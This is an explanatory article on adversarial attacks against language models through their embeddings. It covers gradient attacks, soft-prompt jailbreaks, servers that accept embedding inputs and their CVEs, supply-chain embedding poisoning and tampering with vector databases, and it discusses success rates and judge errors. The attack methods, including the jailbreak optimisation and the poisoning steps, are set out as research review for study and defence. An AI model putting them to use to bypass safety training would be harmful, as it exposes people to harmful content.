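# Adversarial attacks on text embeddings, and why defences on embeddings differ from defences on text

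## How text becomes vectors, and what an adversarial example is

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a piece of text inside a neural network. Networks compute with numbers, so chat models, safety filters, search systems and image generators that take written prompts all start by turning text into embeddings. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a network's input that makes the output wrong or harmful. Someone attacking a system that takes text can change the words or, with enough access, change the vectors directly. Some defences filter or rewrite the text and others train on or check the vectors, but protecting one does not automatically protect the other.

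### One sentence, from letters to output

Take the sentence "I hate this so much!". Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a tutorial from a company that hosts AI models for download, follows it through a small classifier that labels text as negative or positive. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its ID, an integer:

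101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999, 102

Six of these IDs come from the sentence ("hate" is 5223 and the exclamation mark is 999). The tokenizer adds 101 and 102 to mark the start and the end. The IDs are only positions in a list, so token 5224 need not be related to "hate".

Next, the model looks up each ID in its embedding matrix, which is learned in training and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. These rows are called token embeddings. In this classifier each row has 768 numbers, so the sentence is now a table of 8 rows and 768 columns. The lookup can also be written as a matrix multiplication. Each token is represented by a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the position given by the token's ID, and multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's row.

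The transformer layers then change the vectors in the table. Through a mechanism called attention, each position's vector takes in information from other positions. For example, the words "so much" can change the vector for the "hate" that precedes them. Vectors that have passed through one or more layers are called hidden states. The last component, the head, turns the hidden states into one score per label, here 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005.

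A chat model starts the same way, but its head scores every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token from the resulting probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

After the lookup, the model processes vectors the same way regardless of where they came from. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for a program that runs language models, notes that a model can also process embeddings that match no token in its vocabulary. The vectors only need the right number of dimensions. In a direct embedding attack, the adversary exploits this by supplying or altering the vectors.

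### Token embeddings, sentence embeddings and encoder outputs

A model begins by converting tokens into token embeddings, and a sentence embedding is the single vector it outputs for a whole text. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small Google model makes one. The model passes a text of L tokens through 24 transformer layers, which output L vectors of 768 numbers each. It averages these into one vector, then uses one linear map to expand that vector to 3,072 numbers and another to reduce it to 768. The paper also calls the L vectors "token embeddings", but they are no longer rows of the lookup matrix, because the 24 layers have mixed context into them. Averaging is one form of pooling. Other models keep only the vector at a dedicated summary token, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains, or take the largest value in each dimension across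 the vectors.

Search systems usually compare sentence embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product and the length of a, so the similarity stays the same. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to (3, 4), so their similarity is 0. Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, the manual of a software library for such models, gives a similarity of 0.8939 between "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great", and 0.0543 between the same first sentence and "The dog plays in the garden". An attacker who wants to fool a comparison of this kind has to change the vector's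 direction, because changing only its length doesn't affect the similarity.

Image generators usually take the prompt as a sequence of vectors. Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little at each of many steps until a picture remains. A text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors. This encoder is often the one from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, or T5, a language model. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the denoising network receives the encoder's output at every step, along with the noisy image. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) writes this output as a matrix of M rows, one vector per row.

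The text vectors influence the image through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues used in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Each location in the image receives a weighted mixture of the linearly transformed text vectors, and the weights depend on how strongly the image features there correlate with each text vector (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). Disturbing one text vector can therefore affect any part of the image. Newer generators often replace CLIP and T5 with large language models. *GRAN-TED* (2025) cites findings that averaging the hidden states from all layers of an encoder guides the image better than using those from a single layer. A text encoder also has its own token embeddings at its input, so an attacker with enough access could disturb either those embeddings or the encoder's output vectors.

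### Adversarial examples

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), traces the idea back to 1988 and to papers of 2004 on fooling linear spam filters. The term is younger and comes from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f assign a label l of their choosing:

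$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm, or length, of the vector r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the last condition keeps all m pixel values within their allowed range. For every network and image they studied, the researchers found a change that was hard to see but flipped the label. In one example, the network AlexNet correctly labelled a row of assorted photographs, then labelled them all "ostrich" after they were changed.

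The direction of a change to an input matters far more than its size, so random noise does much less damage than an adversarial change. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Networks also partly share the directions that fool them, so adversarial examples built against one network can fool another, which researchers call transfer. Examples built against one digit classifier gave a smaller one an error rate of 20.3%, while somewhat larger random noise gave it an error rate of 0%.

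Later work mostly fixes the maximum size of the change instead, then looks for the most damage within that limit. The limit is usually a ball around the original point x. An L2 ball of radius ε contains every point x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, which in two dimensions is a disc. An L∞ ball limits each coordinate separately, which gives a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. For language models, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) puts a separate ball around each token embedding, so a prompt of n tokens has n perturbations, each of length at most ε.

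To search the ball, an attacker uses the gradient. Training a network means computing a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, and nudging the parameters so that it falls. The same calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this for a quick attack that takes a single step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller ones. In its L2 version each step is

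$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta^t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right), \qquad g=\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta^t, y)$$

where L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the correct answer and α the step size. The projection Π pulls the perturbation back to the surface of the ball whenever a step has carried it outside. If ε is 1 and a step lands on (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, the projection divides by 1.5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). (The "descent" in the name is a convention. An attacker who wants any wrong answer climbs the loss of the right one, and an attacker who wants one particular output descends the loss of that output. Attacks on chat models are generally of the latter sort.)

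Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training of the model. Adversarial training, in their formulation, solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each training example x with answer y, drawn from the data D, an attack looks for the perturbation δ in the allowed set S that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts θ to make the average loss on these worst cases low. Their best model for handwritten digits kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

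If we could compute the inner maximum exactly and the loss there was small, no perturbation in S could fool the model on those examples. PGD finds a high loss but doesn't prove that it is the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better within S, but it doesn't apply to changes outside S. With text, most of the difficulty is in choosing S, which could be a ball around each token embedding or a list of permitted word swaps, two very different sets.

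PGD also needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which can include its defences. It calls an attack black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send queries and see the results. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Transfer weakens the distinction because an attacker can compute an attack on a model with public parameters and then try it on a closed one.

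### Why gradients work on vectors and not on words

Pixel values and the entries of an embedding both vary almost continuously, so an attacker can change them in small steps. For example, the attacker can move the embedding of "hate" by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient, compute the gradient again and repeat. Tokens can't be changed this way, because there is no token one hundredth of the way from "hate" to "like", and changing token ID 5223 to 5224 swaps in an unrelated token.

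A gradient can still help an attacker choose which swap to try. *HotFlip* (2017), an attack on character-level classifiers, uses derivatives with respect to the one-hot vectors to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the loss. For a model with token embeddings, the estimate for replacing token a with token b is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between their embeddings. This estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings, which may be far apart. The attacker therefore has to test the promising swaps and keep those that work. Doing this for many tokens at once is a combinatorial search, with about 10⁹⁰ candidates for a 20-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000.

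This makes adversarial training on text computationally demanding, because it has to solve the inner maximisation repeatedly. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark of defences for text classifiers, Wang and Lin (2025) describe a family of methods that save computation by doing this step in the space of token embeddings. However, the perturbed vectors generally don't match any words.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

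An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label, while an attack on a chat model usually succeeds if it produces an answer that the developer tried to prevent. After a chat model has learned to produce text, developers train it for safety with examples or human ratings that favour harmless answers to dangerous requests. This training changes which answers are likely, but it does not reliably delete the knowledge behind the harmful ones.

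Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests. A refusal can be very short. In the data that Xhonneux and colleagues used, the safe answer to every harmful prompt is "Sorry, I can't do that."

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply despite such restrictions. People write some jailbreaks by hand, such as role-play scenarios, and find others with an optimiser that searches for inputs likely to make the model begin its answer with a word like "Sure". A jailbreak need not resemble an innocent prompt or stay close to any original text, so definitions of adversarial examples for chat models often drop the requirement, used for images, that the change be small.

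### Perturbed word embeddings before chat models

The method of perturbing embeddings is older than the chat models it now threatens. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, wanted to bring adversarial training from images to text and ran into the discreteness of words: a one-hot vector admits no infinitesimal change. They perturbed the word embeddings instead. They strung the embeddings of a text together into one long vector s and took a single gradient step of length ε in the direction that most reduced the probability of the correct label:

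$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g=\nabla_s \log p(y\mid s;\hat\theta)$$

where θ̂ is the current state of the model. They also normalised the embeddings. Without that, the model could have cheated by learning very long embeddings, next to which a perturbation of length ε is negligible.

The aim was better accuracy on ordinary text. On IMDB film reviews, adversarial training cut the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. A variant that needs no labels, and so could also use unlabelled reviews, cut it to 5.91%. Random noise in place of the adversarial step helped less (7.20%, or 6.78% with the unlabelled reviews). But on the short snippets of the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, the label-free variant on its own raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The training also rearranged the embeddings. "Bad" went from being the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth. It had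 presumably ranked so high because the two words appear in the same grammatical places.

Miyato and colleagues said they did not intend this as a defence. They reasoned that a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and that an adversary "presumably does not have access to the word embedding layer". That assumption was fair for a classifier on a company's own server in 2016, but it fails for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

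## Who can change an embedding, and within what limits

Whether an attacker can reach the embedding layer depends on the system, so researchers state their assumptions in a threat model, which specifies the attacker's access, the changes the attacker may make (the constraint) and the result the attacker wants (the goal). *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of chat models, assumes an attacker who sends one text prompt, sees one response and wants that response to break the safety rules. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) assumes much the same goal but gives the attacker the tokenizer, the embedding layer and the gradients with respect to the prompt's embeddings. A model could do well under the first set of assumptions and badly under the second.

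### Running the model

The simplest way to feed chosen vectors into a model is to run the model yourself. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can skip the embedding lookup, give the first layer any vectors of the right length and compute gradients through the whole network. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) starts from this case, with an attacker who changes only the input vectors and leaves the weights alone. Because the attacker runs the model locally, there is no operator to log the requests or filter the answers.

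An attacker with the access to change embeddings can also change hidden states in later layers. In *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025), the attacker replaces hidden states at the positions of the user's text while the model reads the prompt, but leaves the text, the system message and the weights unchanged.

### Servers that accept vectors

vLLM, the program for running language models, can also take vectors from other people's computers. If the operator starts it with the option `--enable-prompt-embeds`, clients can send a tensor (an array of numbers) with one row per token and one column per embedding dimension. According to vLLM's documentation, a chat request can mix such tensors with ordinary text in any order and in any message, including the system message, which normally holds the operator's instructions. The server then splices the vectors into the model's input at the matching positions.

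According to the documentation, operators should enable the option only for trusted users, because a tensor of the wrong shape may crash the engine. The documentation doesn't mention jailbreaks.

NVIDIA offers the same feature and presents it as a privacy measure. Its *Prompt Embeddings* page for NIM, a packaged model server, describes a client or intermediate proxy that turns sensitive text into embeddings, so the inference server never receives the text. The server's usage statistics may then count zero prompt tokens. The *Prompt Embeddings* page for Dynamo, another NVIDIA serving system, describes a server that checks the data's encoding and size, then skips the tokenizer and embedding layer. Dynamo leaves the feature off by default. If a request contains both text and embeddings, Dynamo ignores the text, so a filter that reads only the text field would check text that never reaches the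 model. The page's example sends ten rows of random numbers, which almost certainly match no tokens.

In earlier NIM documentation, NVIDIA required the embeddings to come from the exact model on the server. When that model is public, as Llama 3.1 8B is in NVIDIA's examples, an attacker can easily meet this requirement by computing the vectors on a private copy and submitting them. The server may still be worth attacking if it has faster hardware, or access to private documents and tools.

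### A flaw in loading the vectors

In November 2025 the US National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2025-62164*, which describes a security flaw in this part of vLLM. The flaw concerned sparse tensors, which save space by storing only the non-zero entries and their positions. To turn a sparse tensor into an ordinary table, a program reserves memory for the table and writes each entry at its stated position. If a position lies outside the table, the program overwrites memory that it uses for something else.

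PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for tensors, can check the positions first, but version 2.8.0 turned this check off by default. vLLM didn't validate the tensors sufficiently itself, so a crafted tensor could crash the server and potentially let the attacker run code on it. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the patch in 0.11.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* page rates it as important because attackers could reach the vulnerable code over a network without authentication.

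This was a memory-safety flaw in loading tensors, not an adversarial perturbation. The vectors didn't have to fool the model, and the damage happened before the model processed them. The flaw matters here because it shows that the interface is exposed in practice. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) reports that the first fix merely disabled the feature by default, which implies that the affected versions accepted embeddings unless the operator prevented it. (Neither entry says how many servers outsiders could reach.)

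vLLM did not properly validate the tensors it loaded until version 0.13.0, and even then the check could fail. vLLM turned on PyTorch's check through a setting shared by the whole process, then restored the old value after loading. When several tensors loaded at once, the loads could interfere with each other's setting and let an invalid tensor through, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026). Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

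vLLM's *Security* page describes a further check, on size. A sparse tensor of a few hundred bytes can declare a shape that would fill hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM now refuses anything that would expand beyond 2 GiB. The page also warns that an API key doesn't protect every address on the server. One unprotected address, `/invocations`, leads to the same inference functions as the protected ones.

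All these repairs concern the format of the tensor. A well-formed tensor with adversarial values would pass them.

### Changing vectors between machines

Some systems split a model between machines, so that one machine embeds the text and others continue the computation. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of volunteers who together run models too large for any one volunteer's computer. The user's computer stores the token embeddings, looks up the vectors for the prompt and sends them to servers that hold the transformer layers. For BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, the user needs about 12 GB of memory.

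The servers can also send gradients back, so that users can train soft prompts, which are input vectors adjusted for a particular task. An attacker could use these gradients to train vectors to try to elicit a harmful answer. The attacker could do this with a very large model without storing most of it, although the computation would run on other people's servers.

Companies may want a similar split for privacy. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, keeps the embedding layer and the first and last two transformer layers of Mistral 7B on the user's machine, and runs the 28 layers between them in the cloud. Only hidden states cross the network, at about 8 KB per token. Cunningham treats the cloud as the adversary, and assumes it computes honestly but tries to infer the text. The threat model doesn't cover a dishonest user,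 who could send the cloud any hidden states. Cunningham mentions a malicious cloud that returns corrupted vectors, but leaves defences against it out of scope.

### Tampering with a model before others install it

An attacker can also change the embedding step of a model that someone else will run. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, propose a supply-chain attack of this kind:

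1. The attacker searches a private copy of an open-weight model for perturbations that stop it from refusing harmful requests, and stores them in a table. Each entry records the target tokens, the embedding dimension to change and the size of the change.
2. The attacker adds the table and a file of code to the model, then uploads the package to a public platform as if it were harmless.
3. Someone installs the package. When a user's prompt matches an entry, the added code changes the output of the embedding layer before the first transformer layer receives it.

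If the dangerous word occupies positions i to j of the prompt, the code replaces each of its embeddings with

$$e'_k = e_k + \beta\,u_d, \qquad k=i,\dots,j$$

where β is the size of the change and u_d is a vector with 1 in dimension d and 0 everywhere else. The weights and the prompt's text stay the same, so neither a comparison of the weights nor a text filter would find the change.

Inspecting the package's code might reveal the attack. The attack also seems a roundabout way to cause harm, since someone who can get others to run added code could try to steal their data instead. The harmful answers here go to users who asked for them. The clearest victim is an operator who offers the model to the public and believes it will refuse harmful requests.

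### Writing to a vector database

Search systems often store sentence embeddings in databases; *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) gives Pinecone, Weaviate and Chroma as examples. Suppose each record holds a passage and its embedding, and an attacker can write to the database. The attacker could leave a passage as it is and replace its vector with the embedding of a common question. The stored vector would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with the question's embedding, so anyone who asked that question would get the passage among the top results. The attacker would need no gradients, only the ability to embed the question with the same encoder. The attacker could usually change the passage too, but a person reading the records would notice a changed passage more easily than a wrong vector.

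Elaasar and Lopes themselves study a different attack, in which someone who has obtained stored embeddings reconstructs the text behind them and changes nothing.

### Moving embeddings with text or images

Most people who use a hosted model can send it only text, but they can still influence its vectors through their choice of tokens. An attacker can search for text that produces a desired hidden state or sentence embedding. For example, the attacker could write a web page whose embedding is close to those of many likely questions, then wait for a search system to index it. The attacker would not need access to the system's database, but would have to find real text that produces a suitable vector.

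Models that accept images turn each image into continuous vectors and process these alongside the token embeddings. A user who can upload an image can therefore make very small changes to some of the model's input vectors by changing pixel values, even if the service doesn't accept embeddings directly.

### Which changes count

Write the embeddings of a prompt with n tokens as E = (e₁, …, eₙ), where each embedding has D numbers. Schwinn and colleagues let the attacker append m vectors of any value:

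$$\mathcal{A}_m(E)=\{(e_1,\dots,e_n,a_1,\dots,a_m)\;:\;a_j\in\mathbb{R}^D\}$$

Schwinn and colleagues left the prompt's own embeddings unchanged because an attack that changed them might overfit and degrade the quality of the model's text. They put no limit on the length of the new vectors because they wanted to know the worst the model could do.

The alternative is the set that Xhonneux and colleagues use, with a ball around each existing embedding:

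$$\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(E)=\{(e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_n+\delta_n)\;:\;\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\}$$

If each token's embedding can be perturbed by at most a fixed radius ε, an attacker can make a larger total change to a longer prompt. The perturbations to n tokens, joined into one vector, can have a Euclidean length of up to ε√n. For ε = 0.1 and 16 tokens, that is 0.4.

Without any limit on ε, the set contains every sequence of n vectors. The attacker can then replace a harmful request with the embeddings of any other text of n tokens, keeping only the original prompt's length. A harmful answer then shows that some input vectors produce it, but the model may not have processed the original request at all.

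An attacker who can only change text searches a much smaller, finite set, because each vector aⱼ must be a row of the embedding matrix. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. This attacker can append five tokens to a prompt in roughly 3 × 10²² ways, whereas an attacker who appends five free vectors can adjust 20,480 numbers continuously.

𝒜ₘ(E) includes every suffix of m tokens, so a model that withstood every element of 𝒜ₘ(E) would withstand all of those suffixes. Withstanding every element of ℬ_ε(E) wouldn't guarantee resistance to text attacks, because replacing one word with another may move an embedding by more than ε, and a text attacker can also add words.

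Researchers also limit how many numbers in each embedding an attacker can change. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) varies the share of dimensions that the attacker controls. For Gemma 2 9B, whose embeddings have 3,584 dimensions, a share of 3.125% lets the attacker change the same 112 numbers in every embedding of the prompt. The poisoning attack of Yuan and colleagues changes one number per embedding, and only for dangerous words, but the change β can be large. The attack stays within ℬ_ε(E) only if |β| ≤ ε. A success rate for "embedding attacks" therefore means little unless we know which set of embeddings the attacker searched.

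### What the attacker wants

In an individual attack, the attacker computes new vectors for each prompt. In a universal attack, the same vectors A = (a₁, …, aₘ) have to work on many prompts. With E‖A for the prompt's embeddings followed by A, and F for the model, the universal attacker solves

$$\min_A\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(E_i\,\|\,A),\,y_i\big)$$

where yᵢ is the answer that the attacker wants for prompt i and L is the loss for that answer. An individual attack is the case N = 1. Universal vectors are more convenient, because an attacker can compute them once and append them to new requests.

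The target is usually only the opening of an answer, such as "Sure, here is a guide". *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization* uses such an opening to steer the search, but counts an attack as successful only if the model provides the harmful information, whether or not the opening appears. Attackers may also want something other than harmful instructions. For example, Schwinn and colleagues tried to recover facts that developers had trained a model to forget.

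### Are direct attacks realistic?

Direct embedding attacks on closed models are mostly unrealistic, and researchers who develop such attacks agree. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, call them "an unrealistically strong threat model" for evaluating proprietary models. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* acknowledges that the standard APIs of these models don't let users replace hidden states. Splitting a model between machines doesn't let clients replace them in GPT-4 and similar models either, because clients use those models through APIs, as *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

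Schwinn and colleagues argued in early 2024 that attackers can do plenty of harm with open-weight models, and pointed to Mixtral-8x7b, then seventh on a popular leaderboard. The argument is stronger in late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the cyber abilities that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, for about $1,000 each. On general capability, the group found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

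Government evaluators also find a gap of months. The UK's AI Security Institute placed the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months for previous open-weight models. CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. So an attacker with direct access to embeddings gets a model that is weaker than the current best but would have been close to the best earlier in the year.

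People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, until it stops refusing. Schwinn and colleagues found embedding attacks more efficient than fine-tuning and at least as successful. Fine-tuning also limits what a defence against embedding attacks can achieve, because an open-weight model that resisted every such attack could still be trained to stop refusing.

Direct attacks are still useful to developers of closed models, who have full access to their own systems. Schwinn and Geisler recommend these attacks as a sanity check on new defences. In other fields, attacks on continuous inputs with no limit on size should always succeed, so if a defence appears to stop them, the attack may have been too weak.

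## Attacks that optimise a chat model's input embeddings

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) identified embedding attacks as a way to get malicious content out of open models. A few months later, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn and colleagues) developed the idea into an attack that later studies build on, compare with or dispute.

### The signed-gradient attack

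The attacker picks a target reply y = (y₁, …, yₖ), usually just a compliant opening, and looks for vectors that make the model likely to produce it. The weights and the prompt's embeddings E stay frozen, and only the appended vectors A = (a₁, …, aₘ) change. The loss is the cross-entropy of the target:

$$L(A) = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid E\,\|\,A,\; y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}\big)$$

Suppose the target has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is then 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92. If better vectors raise the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.16. The attacker supplies the earlier target tokens when computing each probability, so a single pass through the model is enough to compute the whole loss. A backward pass then gives its gradient with respect to every number in A. Each step of the attack is

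$$A^{t+1}=A^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_A L(A^{t})\big)$$

where α is the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is 0), so every number in A moves by the same amount. If two entries of the gradient are 0.5 and −0.002, the first number falls by α and the second rises by α, although the loss is 250 times as sensitive to the first. Plain gradient descent would barely move the second. Schwinn and colleagues tried plain descent too, along with a version scaled by the gradient's length and one with momentum, and found the signed version the most stable.

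The attack updates all the vectors at once and, unlike PGD, has no projection step. In a universal attack, each step follows the average gradient over a set of prompts, and the attacker then tests the final vectors on prompts outside the set.

### Results on refusals

Schwinn and colleagues published two versions of their results, with different prompts and different ways of judging success. In the first, from February 2024, they used 520 harmful requests and counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. In the final version, they used HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that includes a trained classifier for judging replies.

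In the first version, individual attacks had a cumulative success rate (explained below) of 97.9% to 100% on Vicuna, Mistral 7B and LlamaGuard. On Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 89.4% with one added vector to 100% with 20. In the final version, the rate was 100% on every model, including two trained with a defence called circuit breaking, and on the much larger Llama 3 70B. An individual attack took about 9 steps on average to produce an affirmative opening, which is not itself a harmful answer.

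The attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with roughly 210 to 2,200 seconds for four text attacks. One of those text attacks also reached 100%, but only on the three models for which its designers had written a template by hand. All the models are from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

Schwinn and colleagues also compared universal attacks with fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, they optimised the vectors on a quarter of the requests and tested them on the rest. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of these unseen requests, against 88.8% for a copy of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned briefly on 100 harmful conversations. The final version gives 91.6% for the attack and again 88.8% for fine-tuning. It is odd that the fine-tuning score stayed the same when both the prompts and the judge changed. A longer fine-tuning run might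 also have scored higher. The experiment supports the claim that the two methods are about equally effective, but a gap of three to five points is too small to rank them.

### Any success in many attempts

A cumulative success rate counts a prompt as broken if at least one of R attempts on it works:

$$\mathrm{CU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1\le r\le R}\; s_{i,r}$$

Here s is 1 if attempt r on prompt i succeeded and 0 if it failed. In the refusal experiments, the attempts were 20 snapshots of the vectors, taken at different points in the optimisation.

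Schwinn and colleagues argue that a model should not reveal dangerous or private information even when someone asks repeatedly. For a person running an open-weight model this is a sensible measure, since retries cost almost nothing. But it can be far from the success rate of one attempt. In Schwinn and colleagues' first version, the individual attack on Llama 2 with 20 vectors scored 68.5% when they judged only the first reply that began with the target, and 100% cumulatively. For comparison, independent attempts that each succeed 5% of the time would give a cumulative rate of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. (Snapshots of the same optimisation are not independent, so the real growth is probably slower.)

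Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a safe reply for a harmful one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated text jailbreaks, gives the measured success rate as η + (1 − η)p, where p is the true success rate and η is the share of safe replies that the judge wrongly flags. A judge with η = 2% would report a cumulative success rate of about 33% over 20 independent attempts, even if the model never did anything harmful.

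The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. When *Escaping Alignment* used a second judge, HarmBench's classifier, to rescore 12 million replies from a small Qwen model, the success rate per reply fell from 4.4% to 0.3%. The final version of *Soft Prompt Threats* also used HarmBench's classifier, so at least its judge was one of the stricter ones.

### What the judges miss

A keyword judge checks replies for signs of refusal rather than for harm. The one described in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts any reply as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, isn't an error message and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. Such a judge can count nonsense as a jailbreak and miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* reports both kinds of error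 in embedding attacks, with repetitive text and empty headings counted as successes, and harmful replies counted as refusals because they mentioned the law or safety.

An odd result in the first version of *Soft Prompt Threats* may be an error of the second kind. Universal attacks on Mistral 7B never scored above 98.1%, and most scored exactly 97.7%, which is 508 of the 520 requests. The paper lists 12 requests on which the attacks kept failing, and every one contains the word "illegal" or "legally". If the list of refusal phrases included a word like "illegal", any reply that repeated the request would have counted as a refusal. This is a guess, but it seems more likely than the model complying with almost every request except those containing that word.

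Schwinn and colleagues added two other measures because the keyword test was crude. The first, perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It was lower for replies under attack than for ordinary replies, which they took as a sign that the attack did not damage the writing, although repetitive text also has low perplexity. The second, a toxicity classifier, gave significantly higher scores to replies under attack from Llama 2 and Mistral, but not from Vicuna. The classifier also missed subtle harm, and a toxic reply does not necessarily answer the question. In one of the paper's examples, a request about one crime produced a guide to a different crime.

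*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization* deals with this drift by keeping the vectors close to the original request. Its attack adds no vectors and moves the prompt's own embeddings from their starting values E⁰, with a penalty on the distance:

$$\min_E \; L(E) + \lambda\,\|E-E^0\|_2^2$$

Replies stayed on topic for the large majority of prompts, and the attack outperformed the one by Schwinn and colleagues on all four models tested. The researchers used keywords to decide which prompts to attack again and used a language-model judge only for the final score, so the attack was not tuned to the judge.

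Language models are better judges than keyword lists, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that they don't measure adversarial robustness reliably. It cites earlier findings that they favour polished style over substance and can mistake replies that only sound harmful for harmful ones. Schwinn and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so we don't know how many would have been useful.

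### Recovering facts that a model was trained to forget

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular information from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. Schwinn and colleagues used their attack to test whether the information was still in the model. The target reply was an affirmative opening without the answer, so the optimisation did not use the information that the attack was meant to recover.

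They first tested a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with GPT-4's help and checked the replies for the right names. The original model answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%) and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). When asked for Harry's two best friends, the unlearned model named Sarah and Tom, but under attack it named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger.

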